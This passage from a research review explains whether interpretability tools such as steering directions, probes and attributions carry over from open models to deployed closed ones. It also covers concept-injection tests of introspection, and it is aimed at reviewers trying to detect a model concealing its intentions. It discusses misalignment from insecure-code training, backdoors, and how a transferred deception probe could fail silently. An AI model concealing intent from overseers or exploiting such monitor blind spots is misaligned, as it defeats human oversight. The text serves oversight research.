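The score runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't use the target's labels, and it uses the target's activations only to choose λ.

For example, suppose a model has two dimensions and the training prompts vary along the first but not the second, so that XᵀX = diag(9, 0). If the penalty λ is 1, S is diagonal with entries 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 and 0/(0 + 1) = 0. If the tool is δ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, then δS = (0.54, 0) and the coverage is 0.54.

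Proposition 1 in the paper turns coverage into a limit on the error. It assumes that the two models correspond linearly, meaning that a source activation x goes with a target activation xA + b, plus noise that averages out. The angle θ between the expected carried tool and the expected native tool then satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖.

The factor κ is at least 1. It is large when the correspondence A shrinks the tool much more than it shrinks other directions.

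Now suppose that the source and target in the example are identical, so A changes nothing and κ is 1. The limit on sin θ is √(1 − 0.54²) = 0.84, which allows an error of up to about 57 degrees. The actual error is about 53 degrees, the angle between the carried tool (0.54, 0) and the native tool (0.6, 0.8). Because the models are identical, this error comes entirely from the prompts used to fit the map.

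A little variation along the second dimension greatly reduces the error. If XᵀX were diag(9, 1), the carried tool would be (0.54, 0.4) and the error only 17 degrees. With diag(9, 9), the error would be zero, although the coverage would be 0.9 and the proposition would still allow an error of up to 26 degrees. Low coverage is therefore a sign that a carried tool may be wrong, but it doesn't measure how large the error is.

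Across more than 16,000 runs, recovery tended to be higher when coverage was higher. The rank correlation between them was close to 0.7 for refusal and both sets of questions, but 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 averaged 99% recovery, while those with coverage below 0.8 averaged 4%. This evidence is weaker than that many independent runs would provide, because the runs reuse the same pairs and a handful of ways of fitting the map.

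No single coverage threshold works for every tool, either. With the ordinary-question map, refusal had higher average coverage than TruthfulQA (0.88 against 0.64) but lower recovery (54% against 77%). With the kind of map held fixed, coverage was almost uncorrelated with how well model pairs did on refusal (−0.05). Such differences depend on κ, which the reviewer can't calculate without knowing how the two models correspond.

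The proposition also assumes a linear correspondence between the models' activations. This seems reasonable for these models, since a flexible nonlinear map predicted the target's activations only slightly better than a linear one. Neither map was very accurate. Halfway through the network, the linear map explained 47% of the variation in activations on new prompts from subjects in the data used to fit it. The transferred tools could still work well because each is an average over many prompts, so errors that differ between prompts tend to cancel.

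### Which disagreements coverage explains

Other researchers have had less success using tools from one model in another. Armstrong's own group, for example, had reported that maps fitted on one kind of problem fail on others. Gaps in what the fitting prompts covered explain this well. In the new study, a map fitted on one subject did far worse on the other eight than guessing their average activation. A single map fitted on all nine subjects did almost as well on each as a map fitted to that subject. But a map fitted on eight subjects still did worse than guessing the average on the ninth, so varied prompts do not guarantee that a new subject will be covered.

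The coverage explanation also fits an earlier successful transfer. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors for two safety tasks: refusing harmful requests and removing *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer's team used models of up to 3 billion parameters and fitted each map on the task's own data. Coverage should be high under those conditions.

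The result hardest to reconcile with the new study comes from *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Syed trained four small models from different families on insecure code, after which they began to put code into answers where it didn't belong. Subtracting a direction found in the same model reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Subtracting a direction found in another model reduced it by 13 to 46 in six of the twelve ordered pairs of models, but in all six, a random direction of the same length had at least half as large an effect. Syed concludes that directions from another model disturb the target model in a general way, without acting on the particular fault.

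Low coverage in the data used to fit the maps may be part of the explanation. Syed fitted them on "aligned activations" from 115 prompts. If this means activations from the models before they were trained on insecure code, those activations may hardly vary along the direction that the training created. Syed also worked at the last layer, where Armstrong and colleagues found that maps were less accurate than halfway through the model.

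Random directions had a large effect when Syed used them as controls for a direction carried from Qwen into Llama, and coverage can't explain why. In Syed's tests within the same Llama model, random directions changed almost nothing. One likely reason is length. Syed matched each random direction's length to that of the direction it was compared with, but describes no step that brings carried directions to a standard length. The carried directions and their random controls may have been much longer than those used within Llama, and a long enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. Armstrong and colleagues based the length of every push on the typical size of the target model's activations. Repeating Syed's experiment with that rule would show whether length was the problem.

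According to Armstrong and colleagues' summary, Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models*, found that transferred steering worked for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and deteriorated below that size. However, Armstrong and colleagues' own two smallest target models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of refusal steering.

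The disagreement may come from the measures. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) describes Agarwal's measure as a win rate at a chosen steering strength. If all steering works poorly in a small model, the win rate will be low, but recovery can still be high because the carried and native directions do equally badly. This may be true of Llama 3.2 1B, whose own refusal direction never made it refuse more than about half of the harmless requests, whereas nine of the other ten models reached 88% or more. Size can't be the whole reason, since Qwen 2.5 1.5B reached 100%.

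Pinto compared how much a direction changed a model's behaviour in chat with how much it did so when the model worked as an agent with tools. The ratio of the two effects depended on the strength at which the direction was applied, so a ratio measured at one strength can mislead. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. In all five cases that Pinto could score, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others.

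Recovery is the same kind of ratio, and the main refusal figures use only one strength per target. Armstrong and colleagues checked the full range of strengths in one run. Recovery was 67% with the ordinary-question map (up from 54%) and 95% with the map for the tool's own kind of prompt (down from 102%), so the gap between the maps narrowed but remained large.

### Probes and steering directions carry over differently

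Probes matter more than steering to a reviewer who wants to detect concealed intent, and they may be easier to transfer between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared probing and steering in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using maps fitted on neutral text.

They converted steering directions and probes differently. A steering direction is a change in the source model's activations, so they applied the source-to-target map to get a change in the target's activations. A probe scores an activation. To use the source's probe w on the target, one can map the target's activation h back into the source's space, as Mh + b, and score it there. The score w·(Mh + b) equals (Mᵀw)·h plus a constant, so Mᵀw is a probe that works directly on the target.

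Probes transferred from one model to another kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. In 11 of 12 comparisons, transferred steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did. Sadeghi and Becker call this a consistent tendency, but nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive under the criteria they had set in advance.

The probe results agree with those from the larger study. With the ordinary-question map, the sentiment probe scored 31.7 points above chance, 80% of the 39.5 points that the targets' own probes scored. An earlier paper, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), also found that probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model were about as accurate in the 160-million-parameter version as that model's own probes.

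Coverage can explain why neutral text left both kinds of tool short of 100%, but not why probes did better. Probes may have done better partly because detecting and steering are different tasks, even within one model. Sadeghi and Becker found that, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best steered the model. If a developer shows that steering along a direction makes its model more deceptive, that doesn't show how many deceptive answers a probe along the same direction would catch.

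### Reasoning models

None of the 11 models that Armstrong and colleagues used is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to think at length in writing before it answers. Leading deployed models are reasoning models, and the evidence on whether this difference matters is mixed.

Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, studied directions for cognitive biases, such as ignoring base rates. They compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models of the same architecture, including two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A direction that controlled an instruction-tuned model didn't transfer cleanly to the matching reasoning model under the same procedure. Since the architectures matched, the likely cause is the difference in training.

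Transfer between reasoning models looks easier. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that shortens the output of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and mapped it into three larger models of the same family, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The mapped direction cut the number of tokens they produced by 30 to 35%, while a random direction mapped the same way made their output slightly longer. It also reduced token counts more than a direction built from each larger model's own activations. The result suggests that a large difference in size need not prevent transfer, though shortening an answer is much simpler than revealing an intention. A reviewer whose deployed model is a reasoning model would do well to choose a stand-in that is also a reasoning model.

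### What a reviewer can do with these results

Fitting a map between two models' activations requires recording both models on the same prompts. A reviewer with ordinary API access can record Qwen's activations but not the deployed model's, so they can't transfer a probe to the deployed model, however well the technique works between open models. They can still use Qwen's activations to estimate which prompts would cover the probe, in case the developer agrees to record the deployed model's activations on those prompts.

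Anyone who has the deployed model's activations may not need a map. For refusal, a direction built in the target from 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests recovered 97%, compared with 103% for a direction carried through a map that used the same requests. Carrying a direction is more useful when labels are scarce. On ARC, a carried direction was worth about 25 labelled questions in the target. A carried probe would be most valuable for concealed intent, where labels are very scarce because nobody can be sure when a deployed model is concealing something.

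Concealment is also the hardest behavior to cover in the map's data. Harmful requests produce the activations needed for the refusal direction in almost any chat model, but no comparable set of prompts is known to make every model conceal its intentions. If the map's data contain no concealment, the transferred probe could end up close to zero or pointing in the wrong direction. It would then raise few alarms whether or not the deployed model was hiding anything, and a developer could wrongly take this as evidence that it wasn't.

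The evidence is also limited to simple tools. Armstrong and colleagues tested linear directions and a linear probe, using only open models. They note that circuits and sparse autoencoder features might need a different kind of map.

Even so, the study gives the reviewer some reason to expect that a recipe that works on Qwen will also work when the developer applies it from scratch to the deployed model. Suppose a linear map A takes one model's activations to the other's. If the average activations for honest and concealing conversations differ by δ in the first model, they differ by δA in the second. A recipe that looks for a difference between averages will then find the matching direction in the second model without anyone needing to know A, unless A shrinks the difference so much that it is lost in the noise. Tools carried from one model to another worked across 11 models, which is evidence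 that such correspondences are common among open models. The linking assumption requires this kind of similarity.

The study also tested more directly whether a tool can be rebuilt in each model, because the researchers had to build native tools in all of them. Their recipes passed in 10 of 11 models for refusal, 9 of 11 for ARC and 11 of 11 for TruthfulQA. The one failure for refusal was Mistral 7B, which refused only 9% of harmful requests before any intervention, so it hardly had the behaviour that the direction is meant to control. Syed's results also show that rebuilding a tool can work even where carrying it over does not. Directions built within each model passed all the controls in three of four families and were borderline in the fourth, while every effective direction carried over from another model failed at least one control.

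These successes needed some adjustment for each model. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the refusal direction had no effect at any strength halfway through the network, but it produced refusals on every harmless request at three quarters of the way through. In Llama 3.1 8B, it produced refusals on 100% of harmless requests at the halfway point and 6% further on. Using the same relative depth for both models would have failed on one of them. The reviewer should therefore ask which layer the developer read in the deployed model and what known cases of concealment it used to check that choice.

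## When an open and a closed model give the same answer, do they have the same reason?

The transfer experiments needed activations from both models, so they could include only open ones. A reviewer who wants to use Llama to explain a deployed model's evasive answer can't look inside the deployed model to check whether the two share a reason. But the reviewer can partly check this from outside by removing one piece of the prompt at a time and comparing how the two models' answers change. *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), did this with eleven models, including three proprietary ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). The paper was presented at an ICML workshop and revised in November 2026.

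### What two log-probabilities reveal

Suppose a model has to answer a question about a short passage with "true" or "false". Its score for each token t is the dot product of its final activation z (after the last rescaling) and that token's vector u_t, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(z·u_t) / Σ_s exp(z·u_s)

Taking logarithms gives log P(t) = z·u_t − C, where C is the logarithm of the sum. Calculating C requires the scores of all the tokens, and the APIs in this study returned log-probabilities for only the top 19. But C is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

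ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z·(u_true − u_false) = z·v

The difference ℓ is the *log-odds*, and v is the direction in which the model's final activation has to move to favour "true" over "false". An outsider with two numbers from an API therefore knows the exact value of z·v in a closed model, though nothing else about z. If deleting a sentence changes the activation from z to z′, the log-odds fall by

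Δℓ = (z − z′)·v.

This is the sentence's attribution. It is negative if the sentence was pushing the model towards "false".

In an invented example, an open model reads a passage about a lighthouse and is asked whether it closed before 2000. The model gives "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 10%, so the log-odds ℓ are −0.105 − (−2.303), or about 2.2. The activation z is (1.1, 3) and v is (2, 0), so their dot product is also 2.2. Deleting the sentence "The lamp went dark in 1990" changes the activation to (0.1, 2), which lowers the log-odds to 0.2 and the probability of "true" to 55%. The sentence's attribution is the drop in log-odds, 2.0.

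A closed model also answers "true" with a probability of 90%, but removing the sentence about the lamp lowers this only to 88%. The attribution is 0.2, so the closed model's answer depends on that sentence much less than the open model's does. The closed model may instead rely on another sentence, about the keeper moving out in 1991, or on information about the lighthouse from its training data.

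The size of a change inside the model can be a misleading guide to attribution. If deleting an instruction moved the open model's activation from (1.1, 3) to (1.1, 7), the change would be much larger than the one from deleting the sentence about the lamp, but the instruction's attribution would still be zero because v's second component is zero.

### Four kinds of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues measure agreement between two models with r², the squared correlation. It is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight line can predict from the other. They apply it at four levels, which require different amounts of access. The medians in the table are for BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers deleted each sentence of each prompt in turn, including the instructions and the question, for a total of 27,516 deletions per model.

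| Measure | The two things compared | Access needed | Median r² on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | Log-odds in both models | Log-probabilities from both | 0.718 |
| Attribution fidelity | Attributions in both models | Log-probabilities from both | 0.451 |
| Mechanistic fidelity | An internal signal in both models | Internals of both | Attention: 0.904; size of the change in z: 0.843; its alignment with v: 0.201 |
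| Cross-level fidelity | An internal signal in an open model and attributions in another model | Internals of the open model, log-probabilities from the other | Attention: 0.002; size (predicting the size of the attribution): 0.108; alignment: 0.257 |

The researchers could look inside five of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They used the other six through APIs. Three of those six are larger Llama models, which are open-weight, so half of the study's "open–closed" pairs involve no proprietary model. The medians for the open–closed pairs were 0.669 for prediction and 0.404 for attribution, both slightly lower than the medians for all pairs.

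When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. Models seem to agree more on which sentence matters than on which word. Predictions also agreed better than attributions on the other three benchmarks. On WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, the medians were 0.224 for predictions and 0.152 for attributions. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, they were 0.791 and 0.334. In the three rounds of ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, predictions scored 0.443 to 0.531 and attributions 0.265 to 0.308. RACE and ANLI have more than two possible answers, so their scores come from a measure related to r² that usually gives higher values. The APIs also left out many of the labels on these two benchmarks, so the researchers filled the gaps with estimates.

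Any two of the open models spread their attention over a prompt in nearly the same way, but this is weak evidence that they reason alike. An open model's attention is almost no help in predicting which sentences push another model towards its answer, partly because attribution can be negative and attention can't. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign and tried to predict only how much a sentence mattered, average attention explained 20% of the variation. Among sentences of the passage, after a correction for length, it explained 11%.

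*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in 16 models from six families. The attention each token receives had an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, compared with 0.48 to 0.63 for three estimates of each token's influence on the output. The models therefore agree less about which tokens influence the output than about which receive attention, but they still agree a good deal.

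### How much of the agreement is real

Part of the 0.451 does not depend on what the sentences say. Deleting the question makes almost any model less sure of its answer, so two models that gave the same answer will shift in the same direction. Chlenski and colleagues estimated this noise floor by shuffling one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position in the prompt, the same correct answer, and the same answers from both models. The shuffled attributions still had an r² of 0.175 with the other model's. When they repeated this with only the sentences of the passage, the floor dropped to 0.017, while the r² without shuffling was 0.404. The passage figure is therefore better evidence that the models respond to the same content.

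A low score could also come from random variation, since hosted models don't always return the same log-probabilities for the same prompt. The researchers ran every model five times to measure its consistency. If repeat runs correlate at ρ_S for one model and ρ_T for the other, attribution fidelity between them can't exceed ρ_S × ρ_T. The lowest ceiling for any pair was 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Adjusting every pair for its ceiling raised the median fidelity only from 0.451 to 0.455, so random variation explains almost none of the disagreement.

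Gemini's five repeat runs were identical, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier, because the model behind the API had changed. A reviewer comparing an open model with a closed one should therefore collect both sets of results at around the same time, and not assume that an old comparison still holds.

### What happens when the answers are held fixed

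Prediction fidelity can be high simply because both models can tell true statements from false ones, so the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 does not by itself show that models agree on answers much more than on reasons. Suppose half the questions have the answer "true", and two models give log-odds of around +5 on those and −5 on the others. Each model's log-odds vary randomly around these values with a standard deviation of 2, independently of the other model's. Over all questions, the covariance is 25 and each model's variance is 25 + 4 = 29, so r² is (25/29)², or 0.74. Among only the questions whose answer is "true", r² is zero. This problem affects attributions less, because each is a difference between two log-odds for the same question.

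The November version of the study checks for this by recalculating both measures on subsets of BoolQ:

| Questions | Prediction | Attribution | Pairs in which prediction is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models correct | 0.883 | 0.586 | 55 of 55 |
| Both correct, answer is "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
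| Both correct, answer is "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap almost closes when the set has only one correct answer, and it reverses among questions that both models get right. On those questions the models agree on every answer by construction, so prediction fidelity measures only whether they are confident about the same questions, and mostly they aren't. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that models agree more on reasons than on answers.

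The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is therefore a poor measure of how far agreement on answers overstates agreement on reasons, and the attribution scores in the last two rows are more useful. When an open and a closed model both answer correctly, the open model's attributions explain 53% of the variation in the closed model's attributions if the answer is "true" and 49% if it is "false". So models that give the same answer often share some but not all of their reasons.

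These checks soften the original claims of *Surrogate Fidelity*. Its ICML abstract said that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" agreement on attributions, and that agreement on predictions is "necessary but insufficient" for carrying an explanation from one model to another. Agreement on predictions is still insufficient, but it is harder to call it necessary if prediction fidelity can be about 0.2 on a set of questions where attribution fidelity is above 0.5.

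According to the abstract, the size of the internal change also only weakly predicts attributions. This is largely because deleting the instructions changes every model's activations a great deal but hardly changes the answer. Among sentences of the passage, the size of the change in an open model's activations explained 42.5% of the variation in how much the sentence mattered to another model. Access to the open model's internals is therefore more useful than the abstract suggested, at least for finding sentences that matter. It is less useful for working out which answer those sentences favour.

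Prediction fidelity is still a good way to choose a stand-in. Across the 55 pairs, prediction and attribution fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.94, so the open model whose answers best match the deployed model's will probably match its attributions best too. Prediction fidelity also takes far fewer queries to measure, one per prompt instead of one for every sentence.

Attributions to sentences are only one kind of reason. Chlenski and colleagues also tested 400 ANLI questions with ten alternative sets of instructions written by an automatic prompt optimiser. Under the new instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on predictions, with an r² of 0.84. But the changes that the instructions caused in one model barely correlated with the changes in the other, with an r² of 0.095. The objection to the 0.718 also applies to the 0.84, but 0.095 is very low, especially for two models from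 the same company. A reviewer who finds that an instruction makes Qwen evasive therefore has little reason to expect the same effect on the deployed model.

### Where Qwen can identify GPT-4o's evidence

A reviewer can't tell from an average over thousands of questions which explanations to trust. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to tell from the open model alone. For each question, they found the passage sentence that most strongly supported the model's own answer, and called that sentence's attribution the model's *support*. In the lighthouse example, the open model's support would be 2.0 if no other sentence had a higher attribution.

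They then ranked the BoolQ questions by the support in Qwen 2.5 14B. On the top third, the sentence with the largest effect on Qwen also had the largest effect on GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other questions. A sentence picked at random would be the one with the largest effect on GPT-4o for 29% of the top third.

A rule that needs no model, choosing the sentence that shares the most content words with the question, matched GPT-4o 63% of the time on the top third. This makes Qwen's 82% less impressive, since it is only 19 percentage points higher. Qwen also provides information that the rule doesn't, such as whether a sentence supports the answer or counts against it.

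The result held for other models. Qwen matched each of the six hosted models on 76 to 86% of its top third and 43 to 53% of the rest. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 70 to 84% and 42 to 48%. Two hosted models typically agreed with each other on 78% of Qwen's top third, so on these questions Qwen predicted a hosted model's answers about as well as another hosted model would.

Qwen's top sentence was no more likely to match the hosted models' when Qwen was more confident in its answer. On the third of questions where Qwen was most confident, the top sentences typically matched 57% of the time, compared with 61% on the rest. A model can be very confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence, for example because it learned the answer in training.

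The screen has two weaknesses that matter for safety. First, the open model answers "true" to over 80% of the questions in the top third. A passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, but a "false" answer often depends on what the passage doesn't mention, which deleting text can't reveal. Second, among questions that Qwen answered "false", the match was only 53 to 68% on the top third.

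The other weakness is that an open model's attributions are a poor guide to a deployed model's mistake when the open model behaves properly on the same prompt. When a hosted model and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, they had the same top sentence on 66 to 80% of questions in the top third. When the hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the figure fell to between 40 and 49%, no better than on the other questions. This matters because a reviewer usually wants an explanation when the deployed model has done something it shouldn't have.

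### Studies with more favourable results

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. They used small open models to explain expensive ones and found that the explanations had over 90% of the fidelity of those made from the expensive models themselves. They used LIME and Kernel SHAP, which remove many random combinations of words from a prompt and fit a simple formula that predicts the model's answer from the remaining words. On film reviews, a formula fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered prompts with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for one fitted to GPT-4o itself. On an exam-style benchmark, the figures were 80.8% and 88.0%.

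These results are compatible with Meta's. Liu's team compared the models only on prompts where they gave the same answer, and scored the explanations by whether they predicted the right label. Two formulas can give different weights to the same words and still usually predict the same label. If most alterations leave the answer unchanged, even a formula that ignored the words would score well. The high score therefore shows that the open model's explanation predicts GPT-4o's answers, but not that both models gave the same weight to the same evidence.

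An open model's explanations can still be useful. Liu's team added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy fell below 80%, then removed the examples that an explanation marked as harmful. On film reviews, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with explanations from Qwen and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% when they removed examples at random. Someone who only needs to clean up a prompt can get most of the benefit from an open model, but a reviewer who says why the deployed model gave an answer is making a stronger claim.

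In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI agents, whose actions may depend on something from many steps earlier. They had three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters read the records of agents running on GPT-4.1, and used the small models' gradients to rank the earlier steps by their relevance to a question, such as which policy an action was based on. With another language model to settle disagreements, the system found the right step 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model they tried. The right step was the one that an automatic process marked in the visible record and people then checked. The researchers say that finding this step is different from finding what caused the action inside the agent's model. An auditor could use such a system to check whether the record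 contains a proper basis for a refund, for example, but not to find out whether the agent had a hidden motive for making it.

### What these comparisons leave out

The Meta study covers classification, where a one-word answer gives two tokens to compare. An evasive answer may run to several paragraphs, and there is no agreed way to reduce it to a single number. Deleting sentences to test their importance can also mislead. If two sentences each say that the lighthouse closed in 1990, deleting either one may change nothing, so both will seem unimportant. A deletion can also leave a prompt unlike the model's usual inputs.

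Attribution also doesn't identify a mechanism. Two models could depend on the same sentence but process it through entirely different circuits, so even an attribution fidelity of 1.0 would not show that a probe built on one would work on the other. A low score is somewhat more informative. If a linear map took one model's final activations to the other's and matched their "true" and "false" directions, the attributions would be proportional and r² would be 1. The observed scores rule out such a map. These scores are consistent with the successful transfers in Armstrong's study, which didn't need a map that was accurate on every prompt.

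The study also leaves out Claude and the GPT-5 family, the models reviewers are most likely to ask about, because their APIs give users no log-probabilities. A reviewer could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question hundreds of times and counting the answers, but would have to repeat this for every deleted sentence. The estimates would also be poor when the model is nearly certain, because the rarer answer might never appear.

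Researchers sometimes pair closed models with open ones. Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, asked Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 to write 1,000 numbered observations about their own processing, in 145 runs. All three used similar words, such as "loop" and "shimmer". Dadfar then used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B to test whether such words reflect anything inside a model. In 50 runs, Llama used "loop" and related words more often when the size of its activations changed less from one token to the next (a correlation of 0.44). When Llama wrote about roller coasters and knitting, it used these words nine times as often, but the correlation disappeared.

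Dadfar acknowledges that the study "cannot directly verify" that the mechanisms in Llama and Qwen are the ones behind the behaviour of Claude and GPT, which would require access to Claude's and GPT's activations. The two open models already differ from each other. Qwen also wrote about loops, but the words that tracked its activations were "mirror" and "expand", which followed slow oscillations in activation size. Dadfar takes this as the same principle at work in two architectures. But Claude's text alone can't show whether its use of "loop" tracks something in its activations, as in Llama, or doesn't, as in Qwen.

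## What if the deployed model has a property that the open models lack?

Dadfar could only read what Claude wrote about itself. Someone who can also change Claude's activations can test whether its descriptions change with them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on nine Claude models at Anthropic. The best of them sometimes detected the change and correctly identified what it was about.

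A developer could base safety evidence on a model's ability to report on its own states, for example by asking a deployed model such as Claude whether it is concealing anything and reporting that it said no. A reviewer would want to use Llama or Qwen to check whether models can report on their own states at all. But the open models may lack this ability even if Claude has it, so a failed check on them would not show that Claude lacks it.

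### Asking Claude about an injected thought

The experiment, *concept injection*, is steering followed by a question:

1. Lindsey made a direction for each of 50 words, such as "bread". It is the activation just before Claude answers "Tell me about bread", minus the average activation for other words.
2. The prompt told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and would do so on some trials and not others. It then asked whether Claude detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.
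3. On injection trials, Lindsey added the direction to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the answer.
4. Another Claude model graded each answer. To count as a success, the answer had to say that there was an injected thought, name the right concept, report the detection before mentioning the concept, and be coherent.

The rule about order excludes reports that the model could have inferred from its own writing. A model steered towards bread soon starts to write about bread, and it could then work out from its own words that something was wrong. One trial didn't count because Claude denied noticing anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

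Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the ordinary Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The range of useful strengths was narrow, because the models did not report weak injections, and strong ones made them ramble about the concept or lose track of the question.

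Lindsey also tested two mundane explanations: that injection makes Claude say yes to anything, and that Claude reacts to any disturbance. Injection didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random directions needed about four times the usual strength to have any effect, and even then Claude reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. Lindsey does not claim to have shown that Claude forms an internal representation of its own state, which is part of the paper's definition of introspection.

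### No successes on Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher tried to repeat the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open Llama of its generation and perhaps the nearest open match for Claude Opus, whose size Anthropic doesn't publish. The researcher injected two concepts that had worked on Claude, love and writing in capitals, at five strengths and at layer 84 of 126, the same relative depth Lindsey used. A Claude model graded the answers by the same four criteria. Llama had no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 controls. It wrote normally and didn't mention the concept at low strengths, and named the concept but wrote nonsense at high ones. A finer search of strengths and tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 found no setting that worked.

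The 400 trials covered only two concepts. If the trials were independent and all had the same success rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate would be 0.75%, far below Claude's 20%. But if Llama detects some concepts nearly every time and others never, the researcher could have picked two that it never detects, and more trials with those two would not show that it detects others.

The researcher lists other weaknesses. They ran the model with 8-bit numbers to fit it on rented hardware, and they used different injection software from Anthropic's. The 8-bit numbers are less worrying because Duan found that 99% of features in a small Gemma model survived 8-bit rounding, though that model and rounding scheme were different.

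### The same Llama with 821 concepts

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model along with Qwen3 235B. They injected Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others at layers from 20 to 90. Llama reported an injected thought in 31.7% of its coherent answers when the injection was at layer 30, and in 4.3% at layer 70. It reported a thought and named the right concept in 12.9% of coherent answers at layer 30 and 0.7% at layer 80. Qwen's detection rate peaked at 53.9%, also at layer 30. Neither model raised a false alarm, but with 50 control trials for Llama and 30 for Qwen, the true false-alarm rates could still be several percent.

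So the independent researcher had been searching the part of Llama where Lederman and Mahowald found almost nothing. At a success rate of 0.7%, 400 independent trials would all fail about 6% of the time, and more often if many of the answers were incoherent. Layer 30 is about a quarter of the way through Llama, whereas Claude's best layer was two thirds of the way through. Copying the relative depth from one model to another was a mistake, as it was with the refusal directions in Armstrong's study.

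The two results don't conflict directly, because Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their rates and didn't require the model to report the detection before naming the concept. Llama might score well below 20% at layer 30 under Lindsey's rules.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that noticing an injection and naming the injected concept are largely separate. When Qwen reported a thought but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses would probably be related to it, such as "toast" for bread. In Qwen, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35. When the researchers stopped injecting before Qwen began to answer, it reported thoughts about as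 often but mentioned the right concept much less, particularly for injections in later layers. The most likely explanation is that the model detects something odd, and continued injection then pushes the concept into its answer.

Anthropic's results contain hints of the same thing. When Lindsey injected the reverse of a concept direction, Claude reported thoughts roughly as often as usual, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no visible pattern. A version of Claude Opus 4 with less training to refuse requests sometimes reported thoughts when none had been injected, most commonly about apples and elephants.

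Tests of detection need careful controls. With the same kind of injection, Qwen sometimes answered yes when asked whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands (29% at one setting) or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16%). At many layers, it answered yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received a thought as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that there is some introspection, because at certain layers Qwen answered yes clearly more often to the question about itself than to any of the control questions.

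### A signal that Qwen doesn't put into words

A model may detect an injection and still answer that there was none. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, which nearly always answers no when asked about an injection. They injected a concept only while the model was processing the first part of the conversation, then stopped and asked about it, so the model could detect the injection only through what it had stored about the earlier text. They measured the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling answers. An injection raised it from 0.2% to 0.3%, a difference too small to find by sampling a few hundred answers.

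When the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer could have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal around layer 60 of 64, which the last few layers mostly removed. The model could also pick the injected concept from a list of nine much better than chance, although it never picked cats or bread.

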